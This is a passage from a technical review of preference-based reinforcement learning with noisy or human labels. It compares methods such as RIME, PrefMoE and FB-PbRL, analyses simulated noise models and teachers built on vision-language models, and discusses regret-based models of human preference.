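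RIME's filter made no difference on Meta-World. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the labels there were mostly consistent and that the filter therefore removed difficult comparisons rather than wrong ones. On D4RL locomotion, the adapted RIME lost about 2.5 points for every additional 10% of reversed labels, compared with 3.4 for PrefMoE and 6.8 for PrefMMT. An agent trained on a constant reward would lose nothing, so a small loss doesn't by itself show that a method handles errors well.

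PrefMoE's experiments also lack constant-reward and random-reward baselines. On the walker's recordings with many expert runs, both PrefMoE and PrefMMT scored higher than IQL trained on the true reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the preference models may have captured something about good behaviour that the hand-written reward misses. But Li and colleagues sometimes beat the true reward with uninformative rewards. The choice of reward model does matter on other datasets, such as the hopper's mixed recordings, where PrefMoE scored 86 and the simple model 28. A constant-reward score would show whether PrefMoE's rewards improved performance there or the simple model's rewards reduced it.

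### Pre-training without rewards

Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, learns about the environment before using any labels. It trains two networks on the recordings. One maps each state s to a vector v(s), and the other maps a state, an action and a task vector z to a vector F(s, a, z). Training adjusts both networks until the product F(s, a, z) · v(s′) predicts how much time the agent will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z, with later steps counting less. The policy also takes z as an input, so a single network can produce many behaviours.

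A preference label then helps to find the right z. Averaging v(s) over the steps of a segment gives one vector per segment, v(A) or v(B). The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts the teacher's choice, with z · v(A) and z · v(B) in place of the summed rewards. Here z · v(s) serves as the reward, although Yang and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward model. The method has no filter for wrong labels, but z contains only a few hundred numbers, which probably leaves less room to memorise errors than a whole reward network. A second stage, which adjusts the networks along with z, raised the average return from 533 to 763 on four Walker tasks and from 663 to 847 on four Quadruped tasks.

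These results are averages over five runs, with 2,000 labelled pairs of 200-step segments per task. A scripted teacher prefers the segment with the higher summed reward and declares a tie if the difference is below 5% of the average summed reward of segments in the dataset. Unlike B-Pref's threshold, this one stays the same throughout training.

The data allow a partial check on the constant-reward objection, because all the tasks for one body share the same recordings. An agent that ignored the labels would therefore behave the same way in each task. FB-PbRL scored 920 when the Cheetah had to walk forwards and 983 when it had to walk backwards. No single behaviour could score highly on both tasks, so the labels must have contributed.

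It is less clear how much the labels contributed to the other methods' scores. Five earlier methods all scored between 199 and 220 on Walker-walk and between 89 and 96 on Walker-run. Scores this similar from such different methods could mean that none learned much from the labels, but the main comparison includes no agent trained with constant or random rewards to check this.

To test robustness, Yang and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the labels. On Quadruped, FB-PbRL's return declined gradually and stayed above the best earlier method's score of 631. On Walker, it dropped noticeably only at 20%. These rates are not comparable to RIME's. The main text describes the corruption as flipping labels, but according to the appendix, a corrupted label is either reversed or changed to a tie. If both are equally likely, corrupting 20% of clear-cut labels reverses only 10% of them and weakens the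 average signal about as much as 15% uniform noise.

The tests with corrupted labels also used simulated robots for which the constant-reward objection is harder to dismiss. In several of the four Quadruped tasks (running, walking, standing and jumping), a robot may earn part of the reward just by staying upright. In another test, Yang and colleagues set the weight of the preference loss to zero and found that performance was worse. This would be a useful control if it removed the labels entirely, but it is unclear whether it did. A weight of zero stops the labels from affecting z in the shorter of their two descriptions of the algorithm, while the labels still determine z in the detailed one.

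On Meta-World, they tested one task, pressing a button from above, using 200 human labels that Choi and colleagues had collected, with no added errors. FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and LiRE 70%, so pre-training made no measurable difference on this task.

Their last set of human labels is for a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. Judged against the true reward, 60% of the labels were wrong for one dataset and 55% for the other. FB-PbRL still scored 70 and 89, although labels this poor should steer an agent away from the task. One dataset consists of human demonstrations and the other comes from a policy trained to imitate behaviour. For these two datasets, Yang and colleagues also added a component that imitates recorded actions, so much of the score may come from the recordings. But the recordings were not enough for every method, since LiRE scored only 4.5 and 14.4 with the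 same data and labels.

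## Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

RIME, TREND, SARA and PrefMoE were all tested with labels flipped at random, so a comparison between a running robot and a fallen one was as likely to be mislabelled as a comparison between two almost identical runs. Mu, Luan and colleagues found in *S-EPOA* (2024) that people make more mistakes as two clips get closer in quality. B-Pref's Stoc teacher also makes more mistakes on close pairs, but an experimenter can't set its error rate directly.

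Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, held the error rate fixed, changed which pairs were mislabelled, and found that the harm varied widely. With 40% of labels wrong, RIME's return on Cheetah-run was 309 under uniform noise, but 0.04 when the errors fell on similar pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. On Walker-walk, errors on the most similar pairs did less harm than uniform noise, with a return of 360 compared with 120.

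### Where the errors fall

Li and colleagues describe an imperfect teacher by a function N(A, B), the probability that it reverses the correct label for segments A and B. The noise is uniform if N is the same for every pair, and they call it feature-dependent if N varies with the segments. They assume that N(A, B) = N(B, A), so the order in which the teacher sees the two segments doesn't affect the probability of an error.

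Similarity noise affects pairs that look alike. N grows as the distance between the segments shrinks, for example as

N(A, B) = min(1, 1 / ‖A − B‖²).

In the raw-distance version, A and B are lists of every state and action in their segments, or 1,150 numbers each for 50 steps of the Cheetah. The embedding version first shortens each list (to 128 numbers for the Cheetah) with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Raw distance is a crude measure of similarity because two segments of the same gait, half a stride out of step, can be far apart even though they earn the same reward.

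Magnitude noise depends on how strongly the robot moves. M(A) is the average size of some chosen feature over the steps of segment A. The feature is the torque at the joints on DM Control and the displacement of the gripper on Meta-World. With Δ = M(A) − M(B), the printed formula is

N(A, B) = σ(β · log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Margin-dependent noise affects pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal sums:

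N(A, B) = 1 if |R(A) − R(B)| is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Because R is the learned reward, the affected pairs change as the model learns. Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted average, α · (feature score) + (1 − α) · (uncertainty score). The feature score comes from raw distance, embedding distance or magnitude.

Adversarial noise targets RIME's filter, which rejects labels with a low probability under the reward model. It reverses the labels of pairs for which the model gives the wrong label the highest probability, starting with pairs the model already ranks wrongly and then moving to those where its predictions are uncertain. A real teacher could do this only if they knew both the true reward and the model's predictions.

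To keep the error rate equal across types of noise, Li and colleagues set a threshold or cap on the number of reversed labels. For margin-dependent noise at a 20% error rate, they reverse the labels on the 20% of pairs with the highest model uncertainty. A batch of 100 labels then contains 20 wrong ones, the same as the average under uniform noise.

Most of the simulated teachers are harsher than they appear from their formulas. Under similarity noise, a pair below the distance threshold always gets the wrong label. A person who saw no difference between two clips would guess and be right half the time, so guessing would produce a 40% error rate only if they found 80% of the pairs indistinguishable.

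### A problem in the magnitude formula

The printed formula for magnitude noise violates the paper's symmetry assumption. If β = 1, M(A) = 2 and M(B) = 1, then Δ = 1 and the formula gives N(A, B) = σ(log 2) = 2/3. If the teacher sees B first, Δ = −1 and N(B, A) = 1/3. The two values always add up to 1, so they are equal only when both are 0.5.

If the order of the segments is random, each pair therefore has an average reversal probability of 0.5, regardless of the torques. Only the cap on reversals keeps the error rate at its intended level. Dropping sign(Δ) would make the probability the same for either order, but no pair would then have a reversal probability below 0.5.

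Li and colleagues say the errors occur in pairs with large differences in torque. Ranking pairs by |Δ| and reversing the labels of the highest would produce that pattern, but they don't state that their experiments used this rule, so the magnitude results are harder to interpret than the others.

### Why the location of errors matters

Suppose ten pairs of behaviours have gaps of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 between their summed true rewards. Reversing the labels on four random pairs reverses 40% of the total gap on average, while reversing the labels on the four closest pairs reverses 10 out of 55, or 18%. A reward model that learns the errors on the closest pairs misjudges behaviours that are almost equally good.

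Guessing on close pairs also leaves more information in the labels than uniform noise does at the same error rate. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 1,000 labels with uniform errors at 40% carry about as much information as 40 correct ones. A teacher who guesses on the closest 800 of 1,000 pairs and answers the rest correctly has the same error rate, but provides 200 reliable labels on the pairs where the answer matters more.

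This advantage disappears if the teacher is wrong more than half the time on some kind of pair. The errors then no longer average out, and the model learns to prefer the worse segment in those pairs. This does little harm if the two segments have nearly the same true reward, as similar segments often do.

A pair near the reward model's decision boundary can have a large true gap. When a Walker first gets to its feet, the model has little training data on standing and may give that clip a 50% chance of being preferred to a clip of crawling. A correct label would improve the model a lot, but margin-dependent noise reverses such labels, which causes an equally large update in the wrong direction.

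RIME's filter can't catch this error, because even late in training on Walker it rejects only labels with a predicted probability below about 0.38. Once the model has learned the wrong answer, its predictions move away from 0.5, and the teacher starts labelling such pairs correctly. The correct labels contradict the model's predictions, so RIME may reject them, while PEBBLE would still train on them. Li and colleagues didn't trace individual labels to check for this sequence, but it would explain why RIME sometimes did worse than methods with no filter.

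### RIME on the three locomotion tasks

Li and colleagues ran RIME five times per condition on Walker-walk, Cheetah-run (which they call HalfCheetah), Quadruped-walk, Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer. They used error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and feedback budgets ranging from 1,000 labels on Walker and Cheetah to 80,000 on Hammer. The table gives the average final return on DM Control at the higher error rates.

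| Error type | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% | Cheetah, 30% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 120 | 473 | 309 | 313 |
| Raw distance | 517 | 360 | 381 | 270 | 214 |
| Embedding distance | 663 | 94 | 369 | 212 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 271 | 440 | 114 | 216 |
| Margin-dependent | 498 | 113 | 182 | 2 | 195 |
| Raw-distance hybrid | 369 | 170 | 295 | 0.04 | 156 |
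| Embedding hybrid | 267 | 84 | 433 | 251 | 150 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 338 | 90 | 403 | 79 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 217 | 408 | 26 | 85 |

At 40%, every type left Quadruped with a return between 58 and 130, too low to tell them apart.

The collapse on Cheetah at 40% came mainly from the model's uncertainty rather than from similarity. Raw-distance noise alone left a return of 270, while margin-dependent noise alone left 2. The standard deviation of the hybrid score was only 0.08, so all five runs failed. The Cheetah earns nothing for standing still or moving backwards, so the agents may have learned to do either. The labels still contained usable information, because the same type and rate of noise left PEBBLE with a return of 280 and RUNE with 240. (Each method's own reward model determined which pairs were uncertain, so the wrong labels were not on identical pairs.)

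The Walker result fits the idea that errors on similar pairs do little harm. The 240-point difference between raw-distance and uniform noise is about 2.7 times its standard error. But PEBBLE doesn't show the same pattern on this task. At 40%, it scored 94 with raw-distance noise and 127 with uniform noise, and at 30% it scored 361 and 535. If the errors did little harm simply because the pairs were nearly equal in reward, PEBBLE should also have scored higher with raw-distance noise.

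Li and colleagues conclude that embedding noise is generally harder than uniform noise and that raw-distance noise is easier, but the results in their table are less consistent. On Walker, returns were higher with embedding noise than with uniform noise at 10%, 20% and 30%. Across all three tasks, embedding noise did more harm than raw-distance noise in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

They also emphasise that at a 10% error rate, feature-dependent noise led to a lower average than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons. All 24 differences are smaller than twice their standard errors. The eight comparisons for each task also share five uniform-noise runs, so if those runs scored high by chance, all eight feature-dependent averages could be lower.

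A fairer test is to count how often uniform noise had the highest average of all nine types. If the type of error made no difference, this would happen in about one in nine settings. It happened in 5 of 12, three times on Cheetah and twice on Quadruped. Chance alone would produce a count this high less than 1% of the time, so feature-dependent errors are probably harder for RIME on Cheetah and Quadruped, but not on Walker.

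Hybrid noise had the lowest average in 10 of the 12 settings, which is more than chance would give, since three of the nine types are hybrids. But Li and colleagues tried several values of α for magnitude hybrid noise and chose one for each task and error rate. If the "optimum" α was the most damaging one, magnitude hybrid noise had several chances to produce a low score, while the other types had one. The chosen values range from 0.1 to 0.9, rising with the error rate on Walker but falling with it on Cheetah.

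### Harder for RIME, but not for PEBBLE

The Meta-World results are more consistent. Apart from magnitude noise, the four types that Li and colleagues tested there harmed RIME more than uniform noise did in 45 of 48 comparisons. On Button Press with 10% errors, these four lowered the return from 3,806 by 550 to 740 points, and each difference is at least five times its standard error. Adversarial noise had the lowest average in 9 of the 12 settings.

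PEBBLE responded differently. The table gives returns averaged over the four error rates. Returns are summed rewards, so they aren't comparable to the success rates that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Error type | Button Press: RIME | PEBBLE | Hammer: RIME | PEBBLE | Sweep Into: RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,805 | 954 | 2,509 | 1,248 | 1,684 | 305 |
| Raw distance | 1,901 | 1,326 | 1,007 | 1,281 | 1,070 | 468 |
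| Margin-dependent | 1,732 | 1,102 | 1,273 | 1,345 | 1,124 | 400 |
| Raw-distance hybrid | 1,943 | 1,098 | 1,069 | 1,570 | 1,327 | 442 |
| Magnitude | 3,352 | 1,096 | 2,599 | 1,276 | 2,700 | 555 |

Uniform noise harmed PEBBLE the most of these five types on all three tasks, so raw-distance errors were not harder to learn from in general. They were harder for RIME, whose filter was designed for uniform noise. On Hammer, RIME's average was twice PEBBLE's under uniform noise but lower than PEBBLE's under raw-distance noise. Like PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE have no filter, and all three averaged more on Hammer with raw-distance noise than with uniform noise.

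RIME had higher returns with magnitude noise than with uniform noise on all three tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME easily detects errors that always occur with large torques, and even more easily when there are many of them. So a regular pattern can make errors easier to filter, as long as the reward model doesn't learn the pattern.

### Do methods without a filter do better?

The paper's abstract states that a method without explicit denoising can outperform a noise-robust one "in majority settings". To support this, Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE under eight types of noise (all except adversarial noise) at four error rates. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

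If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped, and worse only on Cheetah. The average returns in the paper's appendix also give lower miss rates than the text, with RIME missing first place in 81% of cases on Cheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped. On Meta-World, RIME came first in 45 of the 60 conditions in which all four methods were tested.

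Counting first places also compares RIME with whichever of three rivals scored highest in each condition, which depends partly on luck when each method has only five runs. On Walker with 20% magnitude hybrid noise, RIME lost to RUNE by 560.1 to 560.8, with standard deviations of 33 and 233. Comparing RIME with one rival throughout avoids this problem. On the three locomotion tasks, RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE in 62 of 96 conditions, but in only 13 of the 32 on Cheetah.

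Average returns are clearer. Each cell in the next table gives the average return under uniform noise, then the average under the seven feature-dependent noise types that all four methods were tested on.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 491 → 535 | 522 → 452 | 488 → 479 | 320 → 267 |
| Cheetah-run | 497 → 394 | 480 → 440 | 510 → 457 | 252 → 241 |
| Quadruped-walk | 329 → 267 | 168 → 173 | 173 → 165 | 129 → 171 |

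RIME lost the most return on Cheetah and Quadruped when the errors depended on the segments, but it still had the highest average on Quadruped and Walker. The evidence supports the claim that RIME's advantage shrinks under many feature-dependent errors and can disappear, as it did on Cheetah and Hammer. This claim is narrower than the one in the abstract.

Li and colleagues also modified RIME to give less weight to labels on similar pairs or ignore them, and tested this on Walker with similarity noise. Given the true error rate, the modified method consistently did better than ordinary RIME. Keeping only the least similar half of the pairs, which doesn't require the error rate, helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. But the simulated teacher puts its errors on the most similar pairs, so a method designed around this and given the error rate can remove nearly all the wrong labels. The result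 shows how much a filter could gain with this information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the type of noise is a strict assumption.

### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Using one as the teacher takes much less time than using a person, and nobody has to program its errors. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced the procedure that Li and colleagues adapted. The model describes two images and compares them with a written goal, then responds to a second prompt by choosing the image that better achieves the goal. If the answer is uncertain or indicates no difference, the training program discards the pair.

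Li and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on two tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and scores closer to zero are better. In Meta-World's Soccer, the robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. For each model, they also trained an agent with uniform noise at that model's error rate.

| Task and model size | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
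|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got nearly half of the CartPole labels wrong, yet the agent learned, while uniform noise at that rate made it fail completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, such as poles leaning left and right at similar angles. This is plausible because errors confined to close pairs leave the other labels reliable. Under uniform noise, 1,000 labels with 45.8% errors are worth about 7 correct ones. If the model guessed on 916 close pairs and answered the other 84 correctly, the error rate would be the same, but the labels would be worth about 84 correct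 ones.

The other CartPole results don't fit this explanation. With the two larger models, the agent scored worse than with uniform noise at the same rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so these scores could be due to chance. For the same reason, their suggestion that a smaller, noisier model can be the better teacher has little support. The agent it taught learned faster but had the lowest final return of the three.

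On Soccer, no agent solved the task with either kind of label. With uniform noise, the return was 362 at a 35.6% error rate and 3 at a lower rate, so variation between runs seems to matter more here than the labels. One labelling error on this task was not a close call, because the model took the ball to be out of view when it was already in the goal. If a model makes that mistake whenever the goal hides the ball, it will consistently label success as failure, and more labels won't average the error out.

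Li and colleagues conclude that the models' errors resemble similarity noise. They support this with example pairs and the CartPole comparison rather than with error rates at different distances between images. Those rates would also show whether the models choose at random on close pairs or consistently pick the wrong image, which matters a lot for learning.

*Preference VLM* (2025) reports that vision-language models can give useful preferences between whole trajectories, and it combines their labels with targeted feedback from people. It treats the models as suited to coarse judgements, which is consistent with errors on close pairs. Huang and colleagues instead designed TREND to filter out the models' errors. But TREND, like RIME, selects labels by their loss, so it will keep a wrong label that matches the reward models' own mistakes.

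Another response is to change the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) discusses mean absolute error (MAE) as better suited to noisy labels than cross-entropy. MAE's robustness to uniform noise partly carries over to error rates that vary between pairs. A model that ranks every pair correctly and with certainty still has the lowest average loss, as long as no pair's label is more likely to be wrong than right. A teacher that guesses on close pairs barely meets this condition, because it is wrong half the time, but a teacher that consistently fails to see a ball in the goal does not.

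An "error" by a vision-language model also means only that the model disagrees with the simulator's reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that human judgements, model labels and hand-written rewards each define "better" differently. In these experiments, the model judges single images against a written goal. Single images do not show speed or effort, which a simulator's reward may include.

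### What a teacher does with a close pair

Many of these experiments assume that close pairs are hard to judge, but they simulate this difficulty in very different ways.

| Teacher | What counts as close | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, in B-Pref | Similar summed reward | A tie |
| Stoc, in B-Pref | Similar summed reward | Wrong up to half the time |
| S-EPOA's teacher | Similar returns over whole trajectories | A coin toss |
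| CLARIFY's teacher | Segments too similar to compare | None |
| Raw-distance noise | Similar states and actions | Always wrong |
| Margin-dependent noise | Similar predictions by the reward model | Always wrong |

The teacher in S-EPOA gives a random label if the returns of the two trajectories differ by less than ε times the average return of the last ten trajectories. If that average is 600 and ε = 0.2, segments from trajectories with returns of 550 and 650 get a random label. ε therefore sets a threshold, although Mu and colleagues call it the error rate. On average, half of the random labels are wrong, so the actual error rate is half the share of pairs that fall below the threshold. S-EPOA's results at ε = 0.2 are therefore not comparable to RIME's at 20% errors. The teacher can also give a random label to an obvious pair, such as a robot walking and a robot falling, if the two full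 trajectories had similar returns.

Mu and colleagues also prove that choosing queries by how much the reward models disagree favours pairs with similar true returns, assuming that each model's estimate equals the true return plus random error. When the errors are small, the variance of the models' predicted probabilities is about 200 times as large for a pair with equal true returns as for a pair whose true returns differ by 4.

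S-EPOA avoids such queries instead of filtering the answers. Before any labels arrive, the agent learns a range of distinct behaviours, or skills. Queries are then chosen to prioritise pairs of segments that come from skills with different estimated returns and on which the reward models disagree. S-EPOA did better than PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME in most tests on four DM Control and three Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. Its agents were also pre-trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clearer queries.

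*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to fixed datasets. Its teacher declines to compare segments that are too similar, and the method learns from these refusals which segments not to pair in later queries. It was tested on seven Meta-World and two DM Control tasks, each with two settings for how often the teacher declines, and had the highest average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. A refusal uses up a query but adds no wrong label, so these scores measure how well a method uses its queries and can't be compared with results for teachers who guess or answer wrongly.

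Errors can also depend on who answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates four experts on Sweep Into and Door Open, one of whom systematically prefers the worse segment. If all four answer equally often, about a quarter of the labels on clear-cut pairs are wrong, which is something like 25% uniform noise to a learner that ignores who gave them. By the same rule as before, its labels are only as useful as a quarter as many correct ones. The paper's method, TTP, learns how far to trust each expert and gives the adversarial one a negative weight, so that its wrong answers become useful. TTP kept a high success rate on Door Open, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. The method works because every label comes with a record of who gave it, but when a single teacher misses a hidden ball, nothing marks the affected labels.

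## Human labels compared with scripted labels

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human teachers. They asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper to do backflips. The students knew the goal but weren't told how to judge a clip, and nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a backflip reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

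Each student taught two agents in parallel, one with RIME and one with PEBBLE, giving each agent 100 labels in rounds of ten. The program kept each student's labels separate and shuffled the pairs from both agents together, so the students did not know which method they were labelling for. This is a careful design for comparing the two methods, but it is much less useful for explaining why the students disagreed with the written reward.

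Uniform random label errors at a similar rate do far more damage. On Cheetah-run with 40% of labels reversed, RIME's return was 247 with 1,000 labels and 393 with 10,000, and Cheng and colleagues count both as failures. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 100 labels with 40% uniform errors carry only as much information as four correct ones. Either the students' disagreements did less harm than random reversals would have, or a robot can learn a backflip from very little information.

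### What the 40% could consist of

The students may often have guessed. An agent that cannot yet flip produces clips of hopping and falling, and a student who sees two of these has little basis for choosing between them. If the students guessed on 80 of the 100 pairs and labelled the other 20 reliably, about 40 labels would be wrong.

They may also have looked for something the written reward leaves out. If the reward depends mostly on backward rotation but a student cares about the landing, the student will consistently reject a fast spin that ends in a crash. These labels contradict the reward but aren't mistakes, and training on them may even produce a better backflip.

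The students may also have rushed. Each spent about five minutes labelling, not counting waiting between rounds. If that covers all 200 pairs, they spent about 1.5 seconds on each, while the contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds. Rushing would produce errors much like uniform noise.

These explanations predict different patterns in the labels. The table shows what each would look like if it accounted for the whole 40%.

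| Explanation | Disagreement when the written rewards are far apart | Same answer when a student sees a pair twice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing on close pairs | Almost none | 60% |
| A different standard | Can be common | Nearly always |
| Random slips | 40% | 52% |

If errors are random slips, two answers to the same pair match when both are right (0.6 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.4 × 0.4), which gives 52%. If the labeller guesses on 80 of 100 pairs, half of those answers match, as do all of the other 20, which gives 60%. Showing some pairs twice would therefore quickly reveal a labeller who consistently applies a different standard, because their answers would match much more often. Plotting the disagreement rate against the difference in written reward would make it easier to tell guesses from slips.

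RIME's success could also mean that backflips tolerate bad labels, since many reward functions might lead to a backflip and the reward model only has to find one. Researchers could test this without human labellers by training RIME on 100 oracle labels and on 100 labels with 40% reversed at random. If the agent learned backflips from the randomly reversed labels too, the success with the students would be weak evidence of how people err. Cheng and colleagues report neither run.

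Even with these measurements, one task could not show how people label in general. The backflip is not a task in Meta-World or DM Control, and it is unusually easy to recognise. On Cheetah-run, a teacher must judge which of two running robots is faster, and this probably produces more close pairs and fewer differences of opinion. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that more closely resemble human ones.

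### Earlier comparisons

Other researchers had already trained agents on human and scripted labels for the same tasks. The table compares their human-labelled runs with those of Cheng and colleagues.

| Study | Teachers | Tasks | Human labels per run | Human-labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Contractors, and an author on two tasks | 8 | 700 | One per task |
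| Christiano and colleagues, video games | Contractors | 7 | 5,500 | One per game |
| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | Contractors | 9 | 6,800 at the full budget | One per game |
| Cheng and colleagues | Students | 1 | 100 | Five per method |

Only Cheng and colleagues repeated a task with different people, so the other comparisons could reflect one unusually good or careless teacher.

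Christiano and colleagues took their robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, another collection of simulated environments. They compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, and the human labels were at worst about half as efficient as the scripted ones. Uniform errors of about 15% would halve the value of a label under the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule. In the video games, human labels often performed about as well as scripted sets with 40% fewer labels, which corresponds to uniform errors of about 11%.

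These figures are only equivalents, since Christiano and colleagues did not report how often people contradicted the oracle, but they are far below the students' 40%. One likely reason is that the contractors had written instructions for each task. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large joint torques from the robots' rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. The scripted labels were therefore based on things a human teacher could also see. If a benchmark's reward includes something people cannot see, their labels will disagree with it even when they watch carefully.

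### Disagreement without error

A human label that contradicts the written reward may be a mistake, or it may express what the person wants. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* distinguishes these cases. With either human or scripted labels, an agent can do badly because the reward model failed to fit the labels or because the agent failed to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also do badly because some labels are wrong or because the person's goal differs from the game's score.

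The researchers tested the effect of wrong labels by adding errors to a scripted teacher's labels. At error rates of 5% to 10%, the range they had observed in their human labels, performance fell only slightly in most games. Labelling errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain why human labels did clearly worse than scripted ones in Pong and Breakout. In both games, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

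In Montezuma's Revenge, labelling mistakes did matter, but the annotator also penalised the character's deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Annotators in these experiments also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, probably to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress.

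Even the 5% to 10% figure may mix the two kinds of disagreement, since the researchers do not explain in the paper how they distinguished a mistake from a deliberate choice.

Instructions can also make human labels disagree with scripted ones. On the four-legged Ant, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to put standing upright first and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but enough speed could outweigh it. A contractor who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore sometimes contradict the oracle, yet Ant was the robot on which human labels clearly outperformed scripted ones. An error rate measured against the hand-written reward would have counted some of the most useful labels as wrong.

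The instructions for Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, show the same problem on a smaller scale. Under these instructions, a clip in which the arm is close to the target for a while and far away for a while is worse than one in which it stays at an intermediate distance. If the reward is just the negative distance to the target, half a clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 earns the same total as a whole clip at distance 1. The oracle would label these two clips as equal, while a person following the instructions would prefer the second.

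Guessing gives a disagreement rate of about 50%, so a rate well above that is the clearest sign that people are judging by a different standard from the reward. The rate was 60% for one of Yang and colleagues' pen-turning datasets, so the people who labelled it may have followed some rule that the reward did not contain.

### Human labels on Meta-World and D4RL

Yuan and colleagues used human labels on both Meta-World and D4RL. They took the D4RL labels from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback on many environments.

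Yuan and colleagues explain many of their results by how much the annotators agreed. On Window Close, for example, the simple reward model succeeded 75.4% of the time, PrefMMT 74.4% and PrefMoE 73.8%. They attribute the lack of improvement to almost complete agreement between annotators, which would leave PrefMoE's several experts nothing to specialise in. But they report no agreement rates, so the only evidence for the agreement is the performance it is supposed to explain. The differences between the three scores are also too small to interpret, given the variation between runs.

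Their account of the filter adapted from RIME has a similar weakness. They write that on most datasets with many expert runs, where annotators supposedly agreed, the filter lowered performance by removing useful labels. In their own table, however, the adapted RIME scored at least as high as the simple model on all three of these datasets:

| Dataset with expert runs | Simple model | Adapted RIME |
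|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| Walker | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Hopper | 67.0 | 77.3 |

The filter helped most on the hopper's mixed recordings, where the score rose from 27.5 to 44.8. This may mean the crowd's labels there contained mistakes that RIME could detect. However, the adapted RIME also uses three networks, which could account for part of the gain.

Two additions would make this a direct comparison with scripted labels. If several people had labelled the same pairs, Yuan and colleagues could have reported agreement for each task. Because the D4RL locomotion datasets contain the true rewards, an oracle could also have labelled the same pairs with almost no extra work. Training on each set of labels would show how much each method's score depends on human labelling.

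The *Uni-RLHF* paper compares its human labels with hand-written rewards and reports that agents trained on the human labels perform competitively. On D4RL, competitive performance is weak evidence of label quality without a constant-reward baseline.

### Do people add up rewards?

Lee and colleagues based all of B-Pref's simulated teachers on a sum of rewards. RIME's tests and the feature-dependent noise experiments reverse oracle answers that also come from a sum, and the reward model also predicts preferences from a sum. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that using an unweighted sum assumes people don't care when things happen within a clip.

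Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge regret instead. Regret measures how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. When actions have predictable results, the regret of segment A is

regret(A) = V*(start of A) − [ sum of rewards in A + V*(end of A) ],

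where V*(s) is the most reward that any agent could still collect from state s. A teacher of this kind prefers the segment with the lower regret. The starting point matters because a robot that begins on the ground can't be blamed for being there. The end point matters because a robot that ends on the ground has thrown away future reward.

The table uses three example clips, each 50 steps long, of a walking robot that can earn a reward of at most 1 per step. It counts reward over the 500 steps that begin with each clip. Getting up from the ground takes at least 50 steps, during which the robot earns 5 in total.

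| Clip | Sum of rewards | Best possible from the start | Clip plus best possible afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walks a little slowly | 40 | 500 | 40 + 450 = 490 | 10 |
| B: gets up as fast as possible | 5 | 455 | 5 + 450 = 455 | 0 |
| C: walks well, then falls on the last step | 45 | 500 | 45 + 405 = 450 | 50 |

The clips rank C, A, B from best to worst by summed reward, and B, A, C by regret. If a person judged them by regret, the oracle would count all three comparisons as errors, even though the person shared the goal specified by the written reward and made no mistakes.

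The myopic labeller would also rate clip C lower if the clip's last few steps were bad enough, but it doesn't account for what happens after the clip ends. A fall on the last step lowers the labeller's weighted sum only slightly, even though it raises regret a great deal.

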